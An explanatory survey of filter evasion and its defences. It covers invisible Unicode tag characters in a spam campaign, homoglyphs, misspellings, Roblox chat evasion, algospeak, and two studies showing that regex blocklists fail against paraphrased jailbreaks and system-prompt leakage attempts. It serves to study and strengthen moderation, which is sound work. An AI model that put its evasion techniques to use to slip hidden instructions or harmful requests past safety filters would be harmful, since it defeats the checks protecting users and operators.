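In September 2026, Microsoft reported an email campaign that used an invisible character on a very large scale. The emails offered business loans and credit lines, a common lure for fraud or password theft. The senders inserted the character, a tag space (code point 917,536), inside certain words, splitting "funding", for example, into "fun" and "ding".

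The tag space belongs to a block of 128 code points that Unicode originally reserved for marking the language of a text. The block includes an invisible copy of every English letter, digit and common punctuation mark. Security researchers gave it a lot of attention in 2025 because an attacker can use it to write whole sentences that people can't see but a language model can read. Microsoft's engineers wrote a signature, a search rule that flags messages with characters from the block, to find this kind of prompt injection in emails.

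The first version's false alarms all came from the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Unicode stores the Welsh flag as a black flag followed by invisible letters that spell "gbwls" and an invisible end mark. After the engineers excluded these flags, most of the remaining hits came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers testing or forwarding invisible characters.

The signature matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volume then ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million, peaking on February 26. Messages almost disappeared at weekends, which suggests that the senders used scheduled bulk mailing. Volume had fallen by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply again after May 15, though a small number of messages continued into June. Microsoft examined a sample and found a single invisible character that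 split up financial terms, but no hidden instructions for AI systems.

About 96% of the matches came from a cluster of senders with finance-themed domain names. Microsoft counted 148 of these domains on the first day, and the names of the 20 busiest were built from just 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian". The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service, so the messages came from servers with a good reputation. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that invisible characters don't change its moderation verdicts. If that was already true in February, the characters can't explain how the emails got past ActiveCampaign.

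The disguise probably didn't help much against Microsoft's filters either. Microsoft's other layers flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible character. These layers check the reputation of the sender and the links, use trained classifiers, and can extract the visible words from an image of the message. The figure comes from Microsoft's account of its own product, and Microsoft doesn't say what happened to the remaining messages. On the peak day, 1% would have been about 23,700 messages. Microsoft also has far more information about senders than a small charity with a word list, so more of the same emails could have gotten through elsewhere. A later section covers how such layers combine.

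The senders were running the campaign before they began using the tag space, and they continued after they stopped using it. The security company Fortra had already documented an earlier phase. A rule against the invisible character would have caught the senders for only about three months, but their domain names and mailing service offered other ways to recognise them.

### What an unexpected character does to a classifier

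Microsoft thinks word lists may not have been the main target. Many spam filters today are trained classifiers, which an invisible character can also disrupt.

Before a text classifier processes a message, a program called a tokeniser usually cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with a number. During training, the classifier learns which tokens tend to occur in spam. The token for "funding", for example, may have appeared in thousands of loan scams. If someone inserts a tag space in the middle of the word, the tokeniser may instead produce "fun", one or more rare tokens for the invisible character, and "ding". The classifier has learned little about the rare tokens, and "fun" is more typical of ordinary messages than of fraud. If the tokeniser deletes invisible characters before cutting up the text, the classifier gets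 the usual token for "funding". Microsoft describes this effect as a possibility and doesn't report how often it changed a verdict.

The same character can also help identify a scam, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to put a tag space inside a word. Microsoft calls its presence a high-confidence signal. That was true during the campaign, which accounted for about 96% of matches, but before February 9 almost all matches to the same signature were harmless. As with the charity's rules, a match is weaker evidence when scams are rare, so it makes more sense to combine the character with other evidence, such as a finance-themed sender, than to block every message that contains it.

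Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match". But the filter should record unusual characters before it deletes them, because their presence is a warning sign. A count of tag characters outside the three flag emojis that use them is enough.

### Restoring disguised tweets

Cooper and colleagues measured how well different methods repair text disguised with lookalike characters. They took 1,000 tweets with homoglyphs from an existing collection of offensive tweets and restored the disguised words by hand, which gave them 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words. They then inserted these spellings into ordinary and hateful tweets from another dataset. This produced 29,846 disguised tweets with known originals, so they could check how close each repair came. They used 1,100 of these tweets to develop their method and the other 28,746 for the main comparison.

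The score was cosine similarity, which measures how alike two texts are, with 1 for a perfect match. The disguised tweets scored 0.64 without repair. They still scored 0.64 after NFC and 0.62 after NFKD, as expected, since most of the homoglyphs were Cyrillic. Unidecode, a program that rewrites other scripts in Latin letters, raised the score to 0.78.

Unidecode falls short because it converts characters by sound instead of shape. The Cyrillic letter "р" looks like a Latin p but sounds like an r. If someone writes "apple" with a Cyrillic "р" as the second p, Unidecode produces "aprle".

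Cooper and colleagues proposed having a language model restore the text, using a few examples in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.96 when it identified the characters to replace itself. It scored 0.91 when a program first replaced every non-Latin character with a blank and the model only filled in the blanks. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.89 and 0.81 with the same two methods. The language models had an advantage over Unidecode because they could use the rest of the sentence to work out the word.

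They also tested four hate-speech detectors on 700 real tweets. The table gives the detectors' recall.

| Detector | Tweets restored by hand | Disguised tweets | Tweets restored by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 57% | 83% |
| 2 | 84% | 44% | 84% |
| 3 | 51% | 27% | 49% |
| 4 | 78% | 16% | 75% |

The disguises cut the fourth detector's recall by almost four-fifths, and the repair reversed nearly all of that loss. A poor repair can reduce recall. After repair with Unidecode, the first detector's recall fell from 57% to 16%, although a larger share of its remaining flags were correct. Training the detectors on disguised tweets also helped a great deal, but it requires labelled examples of such tweets.

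These results are good evidence against relying on NFC or NFKD alone, but weaker evidence against the confusables table, because Cooper and colleagues didn't include skeletons in their comparison. Skeletons match characters by shape, so they would restore "apple" correctly and would probably do well on a dataset of mostly Cyrillic lookalikes. The language model's advantage should be greatest for characters not yet in the table.

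A language model is also a slow and somewhat unreliable repair tool. Its answer takes at least a hundred times as long as a pattern match, going by the estimate of Ahmed and colleagues in the first section. Both models sometimes replaced swear words with asterisks, which hides the words a filter is looking for. With one set of examples in its prompt, Llama refused to process 95.1% of the tweets, probably because the examples contained offensive language. Both methods also assume that the text should be in Latin letters, so a tweet in Russian would turn into a row of blanks.

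### Taking Chinese characters apart

Many Chinese characters are made up of simpler ones, which allows disguises that the repairs above do little to undo. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). If a writer puts those two side by side, a Chinese reader will usually recognise the original, but NFKC won't rejoin them because both are ordinary characters. The writer can also use カ and ロ, Japanese katakana characters that look like the two parts. A mixed-script check won't flag these, because Japanese normally combines katakana with Chinese characters.

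In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such disguises affect language models used as moderators. They collected 980 Chinese texts from three datasets of harmful content and sorted them into four categories: hostile to a group, abusive towards a person, benign, and too dependent on context to judge. In each text, they marked the words that decide the category, such as an insult. They then disguised only those words, only the rest of the text, or both, using either Chinese components or lookalikes from other scripts. Models that accept images also received the text as a picture.

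The disguised characters stayed readable. Two people who saw 572 disguised forms without any context identified the original characters 99.13% of the time.

The test covered twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In each of the 176,916 paired evaluations, a model judged the same text in its original and disguised forms under the same conditions. Disguising the text raised the models' miss rate on harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and their false alarm rate on other texts by 4.7 points. Overall accuracy fell by 5.0 points.

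Individual decisions changed more often than these averages suggest. Of the decisions that were correct for the original text, only 75.7% were still correct for the disguised one. Accuracy fell by much less because the disguises also turned some wrong answers into right ones. The share of correct decisions that survived depended on which part of the text Wang and colleagues had disguised:

| Disguised part | Correct decisions that stayed correct |
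|---|---|
| Only the words that decide the category | 77.3% |
| Only the rest of the text | 81.6% |
| Both | 68.3% |

Hiding the important words did more harm, but the models still changed almost a fifth of their correct decisions when those words were fully visible. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the unusual appearance of the whole text rather than the loss of one telling word, which is what defeats a word list.

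Models that received text kept 83.6% of their correct decisions with Chinese components and 76.2% with foreign lookalikes. With pictures, the figures were 78.1% for Chinese components and 80.7% for foreign lookalikes. A picture preserves the resemblance between カ and 力, which is not reflected in their code points, but the model can misread the picture. A warning in the prompt that the text might contain disguised characters improved results by only 1.0 to 1.5 points.

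The categories are uncertain. Before discussing their differences, the people who checked the labels agreed only moderately more often than chance, and in the main tests the models matched the labels of the undisguised texts only about 65% of the time. Comparing each disguised text with its original removes part of this problem, because a disputed label affects both versions, but a model's answer may still change more easily on texts that people also disagree about.

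Wang and colleagues advise against treating odd-looking text as harmful in itself, since people also mix scripts in dialect, jokes and decorative writing. This is compatible with Microsoft's advice about tag characters. A filter can give far more weight to an invisible tag inside an English word than to a katakana character in a Chinese sentence, because the katakana character has many innocent explanations and the tag has almost none.

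## Misspellings, symbol swaps and split words

A lookalike character works because the reader doesn't notice it. A scammer can also change "funding" visibly, to "fundng", "fund1ng" or "f u n d i n g", and rely on the treasurer to understand it anyway. These spellings use ordinary letters, digits and spaces, so Unicode normalisation doesn't change them. A program that corrects them has to guess which word the writer meant, and it will sometimes guess wrong.

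### Counting the near misses

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Fundng" is one edit from "funding" because inserting an "i" corrects it. "Fudning" is two edits away, although the typist only swapped two letters, so many programs also count a swap of neighbouring letters as a single edit.

A program finds the distance by comparing the beginnings of the two words and working towards the ends. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. Then

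D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

where c is 0 if the two latest letters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and keeping or substituting a letter. If one of the beginnings is empty, the distance is simply the length of the other. For two seven-letter words, the program fills in a table of 8 × 8 = 64 numbers, and the last one is the answer.

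With the 26 letters of the English alphabet, "funding" has the following neighbours at distance one:

- 7 deletions, one for each letter.
- 7 × 25 = 175 substitutions.
- 201 insertions. There are eight places to insert any of 26 letters, which makes 208, but doubling a letter gives the same string whether the copy goes before or after the original, so 7 of them are repeats.

That makes 383 strings. At distance two, substitutions alone give another 13,125.

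A computer can check for all 383 quickly, but they include "finding", "founding" and "fending", and a charity gets plenty of honest email about research findings and founding members. Distance two adds "lending", "sending", "pending" and "landing". Short words are more easily confused with other ordinary words. "Loan" has only 230 neighbours at distance one, but they include "load", "loaf", "lean", "loin" and "moan". A sensible filter therefore permits no edits in short words and perhaps one in longer ones.

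The administrator can also set the filter to ignore near misses that are dictionary words. It then allows "finding" but still blocks "fundng". But a scammer can write "Founding approved, reply today", which the treasurer will probably take for a typing error. The filter also still blocks names that aren't in the dictionary, such as the Swedish surname Fundin.

### Digits, sounds and gaps

Leetspeak replaces letters with digits or symbols that resemble them, such as 3 for "e" or @ for "a". It dates from the bulletin boards of the 1980s, computers that people dialled into to exchange messages and files. According to one theory, users invented it to get past the operators' word filters. Like homoglyphs, these substitutions defeat filters that compare code points.

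The usual fix is a substitution table that turns each symbol back into a letter before matching. Some symbols can stand for more than one letter, such as 1 for "i" or "l", so the program has to try each option. A word with three such symbols, each with two options, has 2^3 = 8 readings. The table can also turn ordinary numbers into words, such as the order number 1055 into "loss". Applying the table only to words that mix letters with digits or symbols avoids this, but misses words spelled entirely in digits. Digits that stand for a sound, as in "gr8", need separate entries.

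Phonetic spelling changes a word's letters but keeps its sound. "Phunding" is two edits from "funding", so it escapes a filter that allows only one. A program can instead compare codes that represent pronunciation. Soundex, an old code for indexing surnames, keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the next three consonant sounds into digits. It gives "funding" the code F535, but "finding" and "fountain" get the same code, while "phunding" gets P535 and still escapes. Later codes such as Metaphone treat "ph" as an "f", but they also ignore vowels inside a word, so "finding" still matches "funding".

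Spaces or punctuation between the letters, as in "f.u.n.d.i.n.g", defeat the search for seven consecutive code points. The filter can delete these separators from the copy it checks, but then an honest email about a "refund in Germany" becomes "refundingermany", which contains "funding". This is the Scunthorpe problem again, and a whole-word rule can't solve it because deleting the separators also removes the word boundaries.

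Joining only runs of single letters is safer. That repairs "f u n d i n g" but not "fund ing". The program could also join two neighbouring fragments when at least one of them isn't a word, which catches "fund ing" but still misses "fun ding". The order of the repairs also matters. If the program deletes punctuation before it applies the substitution table, "fund!ng" becomes the misspelling "fundng".

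### Words and requests in several messages

A chat filter usually checks each message as it arrives. If someone sends "fun" and then "ding", a rule against "funding" matches neither message, but other users see the two pieces one above the other. The repairs described so far can't help, because the filter never checks the whole word at once.

To catch a word or phrase split across messages, the filter has to match over a window of several recent messages joined together. It should join them both with and without a space, since the sender may have split a phrase between words or a word in the middle. In a busy chat, other people's messages come between the pieces, so the filter needs a separate window for each sender. Two accounts can evade this by sending one piece each. A single sender can also put a harmless message between the pieces, and a rule loose enough to skip over it will match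 a lot of innocent conversation.

Timing is also a problem, because everyone has already seen "fun" by the time "ding" arrives. Blocking the second piece may be enough for a single word, but it's less useful when the first message contained most of a phone number. Holding every message until the next few arrive would avoid this, but nobody would want to chat with that delay.

People can split a request to a chatbot across several messages in the same way. The language model normally receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so it can put the parts together, but a filter that checks only the latest message can't. Checking the whole conversation each time fixes this, but the filter then has to process much more text. In a conversation of 50 equally long messages, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 messages' worth of text instead of 50. This takes little computation with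 a regex but a lot with a large model.

### Correcting the spelling first

Edit-distance matching compares a suspicious word only with the blocklist, while a spelling corrector compares it with a whole vocabulary. A good corrector also uses the rest of the sentence, so it can leave "finding" unchanged in a sentence about research and correct "fundng" to "funding" before the filter looks for matches.

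Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested this idea on a trained classifier instead of a word list. The classifier, based on Google's 2018 language model BERT, judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The simulated attacker could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It could edit only the inside of words with at least four letters, because people can usually still read a word if its first and last letters are right.

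The attacker tried the permitted edits until one changed the classifier's output. A single edit per review lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is worse than random guessing. Human readers checked 50 of the altered reviews that the classifier had misclassified and found that 48 still conveyed the original opinion.

Pruthi and colleagues then put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. This small neural network reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, but not their order. "Fudning" and "funding" therefore produce the same input, so swapping inner letters doesn't change the recogniser's prediction.

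The recogniser had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and used a fallback for any others. One version passed these to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. Another replaced them with the neutral word "a". The table shows the classifier's accuracy when the attacker could use any of the four kinds of edit.

| Defence | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
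| More training on misspelled reviews that had fooled it | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser with a second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recogniser with a neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The extra training barely helped, since the classifier didn't learn to handle misspellings of other words. The version with the neutral word resisted attacks slightly better than the version with the second recogniser, even though it got more words wrong (10.6% compared with 6.9%). An attacker who can try hundreds of misspellings needs only one that works, but if the recogniser turns most of them into the same neutral word, the attacker has fewer different inputs to try on the classifier.

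In a second task, judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, the neutral-word version lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% because it changed correctly spelled names. Running it before a blocklist could also make the blocklist less effective. If a listed word were missing from the recogniser's vocabulary, the recogniser would replace it with "a" and the rule would never match. A developer could avoid this by first adding every listed word to the vocabulary.

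### Building typos into the classifier

Four years later, Google tried to make the correction step unnecessary with *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a text vectoriser, which is a program that turns words into the lists of numbers a classifier works with. A misspelling, like an invisible character, makes an ordinary tokeniser break a word into unfamiliar pieces. RETVec does without the tokeniser's fixed vocabulary. It writes the code point of each character as 24 binary digits and uses up to 16 characters per word, which makes 384 digits. A small neural network then compresses these into 256 numbers.

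This network was trained on words from 157 languages, most of them with random typos. Each training batch paired two versions of the same word, and the network learned to give similar numbers to both versions and different numbers to different words. "Fundng" should therefore get numbers close to those for "funding", even if nobody has listed that misspelling.

Three automated methods of misspelling words, one of them from Pruthi and colleagues, succeeded against a news classifier in 71.3% of attempts when it used a common tokeniser called SentencePiece and in 44.8% when it used RETVec. Without RETVec's small network, the success rate was 45.6%, so nearly all of the improvement in this test came from how RETVec encodes characters. The typo training mattered more when misspellings were random and frequent.

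This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which a classifier that read single characters was more fragile than one that read whole words. The models and tasks were different, so reading characters may help in some designs and hurt in others. The attack also still works almost half the time, so the problem is not solved.

Google's best evidence came from Gmail, where RETVec raised the spam filter's recall by about 0.51 percentage points with the false positive rate held at 0.80%, and caught 38% of the spam that the old version would have missed. Together, these gains imply that missed messages fell from about 134 to 83 in every 10,000 spam emails. Google (2023) announced this as a 38% improvement in the spam detection rate, which sounds like a much larger change. It also reported 19.4% fewer false positives and 83% less use of its specialised AI chips. The recall figure comes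 from Google's internal test data and covers spam of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from misspelled messages.

### Large models that read through the damage

RETVec didn't become the standard way to feed text to chatbots. Bursztein and colleagues had trouble using it in models that generate text, because its 256 numbers don't convert easily back into words. Researchers continued to train models on misspellings, and *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a version that picks the alterations that harm the model's performance most. *perturber* (2026) offers a program that produces typos, leetspeak and other disguises so developers can test their own systems.

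The bigger change was that large language models turned out to read damaged text rather well without a special encoder. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every character of school mathematics problems, which breaks every word into single letters with noise in between. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a large Chinese model, still solved 88.5% of the problems, compared with 94.4% of the clean ones. With three invisible characters after each visible one, it solved 70.6%.

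Smaller models did much worse. Qwen3-30B's score fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one inserted character and to 2.2% with three. Telling it to remove the noise before answering raised its one-character score to 72.8%. When Qwen3-30B wrote out the clean problem, it produced whole words at a time instead of copying letters and skipping the noise. Zhuo and colleagues therefore suspect that it had recovered the meaning before it began to rewrite.

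A mathematics test is only indirect evidence about moderation, but it suggests a mismatch between filters and the models they protect. Operators prefer small, fast filters and often put them in front of a much larger model. The filter can then miss a disguised request that the model can still interpret. Correcting spelling in the filter reduces this problem, as does checking the model's answer, where the user's misspellings may no longer appear.

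### Two million messages on Roblox

Most of these experiments used computer-generated misspellings. To see what people do, Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied chat in four popular games on Roblox, where many players are children. Roblox offers no way to download chat messages, so the team recorded 336 hours of the chat window on public servers in 2024 and 2025 and used software to transcribe the video. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. In a sample also transcribed by hand, the software recovered about 92% of messages.

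Roblox replaces text that it blocks with a row of hash marks, which appeared in 88,273 messages (4.3%). The harmful messages it missed were harder to find. The researchers grouped the chat into 38,856 conversations of about 50 messages and labelled 2,000 by hand to choose among four language models. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, found 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only about a third of those it flagged were unsafe.

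They ran this model on the whole collection and focused on the conversations it most confidently labelled unsafe. The paper gives 5,208 conversations with that label in one place and 7,254 unsafe conversations in another, but neither figure counts confirmed cases. People then read conversations, sorted by type of harm, until no new patterns appeared. They read 440 and confirmed 322 as unsafe. These included users trying to win a child's trust for sexual purposes, as well as threats, harassment and exchanges of contact details. Roblox's filter was fairly good at masking single swear words but much worse at recognising harm that developed over several messages.

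To study evasion, the team looked at what users did after a block. They chose only users with at least seven masked messages, from different games and from groups that the filter had masked at different rates. They read 12,612 messages by 94 of these users and stopped when further users added no new techniques. The table lists the six strategies they found and the repair that seems to fit each one best.

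| Strategy | What users did after a block | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Sent the blocked sentence or word again in pieces | Matching over a window of messages |
| Rewording | Changed the order of a sentence, or wrote digits as words | Rules for both forms, or a model that judges meaning |
| Altered spelling | Added, dropped or changed letters, or inserted punctuation | Spelling correction and removal of separators |
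| Leetspeak | Replaced letters with digits or symbols | Substitution table |
| Code words | Used an abbreviation or substitute that the context explained | Frequently updated lists, or a model that judges context |
| Probing | Tried one variant after another until something passed | Limits on repeated attempts |

Splitting was the most frequent strategy in the messages studied. That makes sense in a live chat, where a user can respond to the hash marks within seconds. The marks also provide the feedback that the search methods in the second section require. One user who couldn't name another chat service tried an abbreviation, complained about the filter, and then described the name piece by piece. Users often combined strategies, and a partly masked sentence sometimes left enough words visible for others to guess the rest. The next section covers code words, which need a different kind of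 fix from misspellings.

The study doesn't show how common evasion is or how often it succeeds. Kaushik and Hasan chose the 94 users for variety and because the filter had already blocked them many times, so they don't represent the other 105,000. The recordings cover only public servers, and the researchers couldn't read the text behind the hash marks. Some of the strange spellings may not have been disguises, because many players were young and misspelled words by accident, and the transcription software also made mistakes.

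Roblox already used trained models, not just a word list, and its filter sometimes masked whole phrases in a way that suggests it used context. Kaushik and Hasan still recommend more pattern matching for spelling variants. They think regexes and approximate matching, with regularly updated lists of slang, might catch these better than language models and at lower cost, leaving the models free for cases such as grooming. They also want Roblox to judge conversations instead of single messages. Since doing this for every user would be very expensive, they suggest concentrating on people the filter has repeatedly blocked. Their data give this some support, because a small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages.

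Roblox has changed its filter since the recordings. In March 2026, Roblox (2026) announced that its small specialised models now pass uncertain cases to very large ones, and reported that its experiments showed better detection of leetspeak and more sophisticated evasion. ARY News' *Roblox launches AI chat filter to rephrase offensive language* reports that the system also rewrites some offensive messages. A prober can still tell from a rewritten message that the filter has acted. No independent test comparable to Kaushik and Hasan's has yet evaluated the new system.

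Progress in English also doesn't carry over automatically to other languages, because dictionaries, substitution tables and sound codes all depend on the language. In November 2026, Al Shouk reported in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that Roblox could detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats but had no comparably effective tools for Arabic. Roblox had switched chat off altogether in the United Arab Emirates.

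## New wording for the same meaning

"Fund1ng" is an altered spelling of "funding", so a program can repair it and find the listed word. "Money for your project" conveys the same offer in ordinary characters and correct spelling, so the repairs in the last two sections leave it unchanged and the charity's rule still finds no match.

Approximate matching doesn't help either, because edit distance measures spelling. "Money" is six edits from "funding" and "Sunday" is only four, so a filter that allowed enough edits to catch "money" would also flag every email that mentions Sunday. To catch a paraphrase, a filter needs either a list that already contains the new wording or some way to judge meaning.

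### Ways around a listed word

The table shows how a scammer might reword the offer of funding, and what happens if the administrator tries to list the new wording.

| Method | Example | Problem for a list |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Your grant is ready" | Real donors write about grants too |
| Metaphor | "Your ship has come in" | Each idiom needs its own entry |
| Translation | "Votre financement est approuvé" | Each language needs its own list |
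| Indirect request | "Where should we send it?" | No word is suspicious outside its context |
| Code word | "The parcel is ready" | The word has an innocent everyday use |

A charity's mail administrator can easily find synonyms in a thesaurus, but can't block "grant", "award" and "donation" without losing much of the charity's legitimate mail. Blocking whole phrases causes fewer false alarms. If the administrator thinks of five ways to say each word in "Funding approved, reply today", a single regex with five alternatives at each position matches all 5^4 = 625 versions. A message that uses a sixth synonym for any of the four words, or a different word order, still gets past the regex.

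Covering other languages makes the list much longer. German has "Förderung", "Fördermittel" and "Zuschuss" for what an English email might call funding, and each has its own grammatical endings. A list of 200 English phrases would grow to at least 10,000 entries in 50 languages. The administrator could have a program translate every message into English before matching, but the filter would still miss a message if the translation used a synonym such as "grant" or "subsidy" instead of the listed word.

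Indirect requests are even harder for filters to catch. A scammer who wants bank details can ask "Where should we send it?", which is a normal question from a courier. A chatbot user can similarly present a harmful request as a hypothetical or part of a story. The words that would trigger a filter may not appear until the answer, which is one reason to check answers as well as prompts.

### From respelled tags to no tags

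Instagram's attempts to restrict posts that promote eating disorders show how people move from new spellings to no telltale words at all. The company blocked searches for some of the tags used to find these posts and added warnings to others. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied how users responded, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users had coined variants of the blocked tags, as the deliberate misspelling in the paper's title suggests.

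*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study of more than two million posts, found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. The second tag in the title is one edit from the first and the third is two edits away, so a filter that looks for the first tag and allows one edit would catch the second but miss the third. Some of this variation may not be evasion, since Stewart and colleagues note that distinctive language also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders.

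A moderator can still correct a misspelled tag, but by 2018 some users had stopped adding tags or other text that connected their posts to eating disorders, according to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018). A text filter has nothing to match in such posts. Even a person may find them hard to judge, since many don't openly promote an eating disorder.

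### Algospeak

People call this kind of coded language algospeak, a blend of "algorithm" and "speak" that dates from about 2021. TikTok users write "unalive" for "kill" and "accountant" for "sex worker". Some anti-vaccination groups on Facebook renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party". In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

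Some of these terms are easier to blocklist than others. "Unalive" is a new word with almost no other use, so a platform can block it with few false matches until users replace it. "Accountant" is an ordinary word, and a rule against it would also flag posts about real accountants. The platform could flag it only when other suspicious words appear nearby, but users can replace those words too.

A code word works only if its readers know it, which limits who can use one. Members of an online community learn its vocabulary from each other. A scammer writing to a charity's treasurer for the first time can't rely on a code, because the treasurer would take the words literally. And when a term spreads widely enough for strangers to understand it, moderators can learn it too. In 2024, researchers found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could often work out what algospeak meant, especially when they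 supplied example sentences. Such examples don't exist for a code that two people have only just agreed on.

Many people who use algospeak aren't trying to do harm. Some discuss their own experience of self-harm or sexual violence and fear that naming it will trigger a filter and get them penalised. They may be avoiding a rule that doesn't exist, since platforms rarely publish their lists of filtered terms, and a TikTok spokeswoman has called such fears misplaced. The codes also cause misunderstandings. The actress Julia Fox replied unsympathetically to a TikTok post about "mascara", not knowing that it referred to sexual abuse, and later apologised.

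Blocking a list of code words affects different kinds of speakers. If a platform blocks "unalive", it stops some threats but also some conversations in which people support each other. Users will probably look for another word, which the platform will then have to find and block.

### Sixty attacks and 300 paraphrases

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured how much protection a list of phrases loses when a language model rewords the attacks. He worked from the software security project OWASP's list of major risks to applications built on language models. The two most relevant here are jailbreaks and system-prompt leakage, in which a chatbot reveals the hidden instructions its operator gave it.

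Maiorano wrote four small programs that imitate chatbots. The first had no defences. The second refused any message that matched one of eight regexes, most of them aimed at well-known jailbreak phrases. The third had only budget controls, which capped the length of answers, allowed a single model, and limited each IP address to five requests a second. The fourth combined the regexes and budget controls, required a login to see the list of tools, and removed passwords and personal data.

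He first ran a fixed set of 17 attacks. The undefended program produced 12 recorded failures for jailbreaks and three for leakage. The test could try one attack in several ways, so a single attack could account for more than one failure. The program with eight regexes produced none, but the test was easy to pass because the regexes closely matched the phrases in those attacks. A developer who ran only this test would have reported complete protection against both risks.

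Next, Maiorano collected 60 attacks and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write five paraphrases of each, keeping the intent but avoiding the original's trigger words. The table shows how many messages the eight regexes blocked.

| Type of attack | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System-prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
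| Three other types | 0 of 32 (0%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |

The middle column is at least as bad for the filter as the last one. The filter missed four out of five jailbreaks before anyone reworded them, because the larger collection contained phrases that weren't on the list. Paraphrasing then removed most of the remaining protection.

The regexes blocked so few of the original messages that the drop in block rates depends on very few cases. If they had blocked one fewer of the original leakage attempts, the starting rate for leakage would have been 12.5% instead of 25%. Maiorano calculated that if rewording made no difference, gaps at least as large as these would have a probability of 0.04 for jailbreaks and 0.02 for leakage. This calculation treats all the paraphrases as independent, but each group of five comes from the same original, so the evidence is weaker than these probabilities suggest.

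It is also unclear how many of the 300 paraphrases were still attacks, because Maiorano checked only 15 by hand. If a paraphrase had become harmless, the filter was right to let it through. He argues that the result would remain statistically significant even if half of the paraphrases had lost their intent. But if the five blocked jailbreaks were in the half that kept it, leaving out the harmless half makes the comparison 4 of 20 against 5 of 50 for jailbreaks, and 2 of 8 against 0 of 20 for leakage. The probabilities then rise to about 0.26 and 0.07, and neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

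The instruction to avoid trigger words partly determined the outcome, since a phrase filter can't match phrases that the paraphraser has removed. The test is still fair, because an attacker who knows the rules would also avoid those words, but it measures the effect of deliberate evasion. People who rephrase a request without thinking about the filter might keep more of the listed words.

The block rate for budget controls didn't drop when messages were paraphrased, but the comparison is little evidence of how good these controls are. In an early run, the programs with budget controls seemed to block at least 98% of messages. The test had sent its 360 messages faster than the limit of five a second, so the programs rejected nearly everything regardless of content. After Maiorano added a pause between messages, the program with only budget controls blocked none of the originals, so its rate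 couldn't fall, and it blocked none of the paraphrases either. Budget controls don't depend on wording, for reasons a later section explains.

Maiorano also tested the full set of defences with the real Gemini 2.5 Flash. The block rates were the same as for the regexes alone, and he concludes that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable in this set-up. The scoring casts doubt on this because it had the same weakness as the regexes. It counted a message as blocked only if the reply contained one fixed refusal phrase or the system returned an error code. If Gemini declined in different words, the test would have recorded the attack as successful.

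These results come from one researcher, mostly from tests on programs that echo their input, and one model wrote all the paraphrases, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to other filters. The comparison between the two sets of original attacks is more generally useful, because it shows that a filter can score perfectly on the phrases its developer had in mind and poorly on other attacks with the same aim.

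### Nine patterns and ten harmless prompts

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested a blocklist of nine regexes in front of two real models. The patterns targeted invented personas without restrictions, commands to override earlier instructions, and signs of encoded text. Each model received ten prompts with disguised text and ten role-play prompts.

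Out of 20 attacks, the number that succeeded fell from 10 to 7 with Mistral-7B and from 9 to 5 with Llama-3.1-8B. These drops of 15 and 20 percentage points amount to only three and four prompts. Some of the change could be chance, because the models' output is partly random and Niloy and Rahaman ran each prompt once.

Their scoring had a problem similar to Maiorano's. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters. The list used straight apostrophes, but some models wrote "can’t" with a curly one, so the program missed some of their refusals. In the wider study, at least 80 of the 472 replies that the program counted as successful attacks were refusals with curly apostrophes, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B. The blocklist may therefore get credit for stopping prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Niloy and Rahaman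 call these defence test results provisional.

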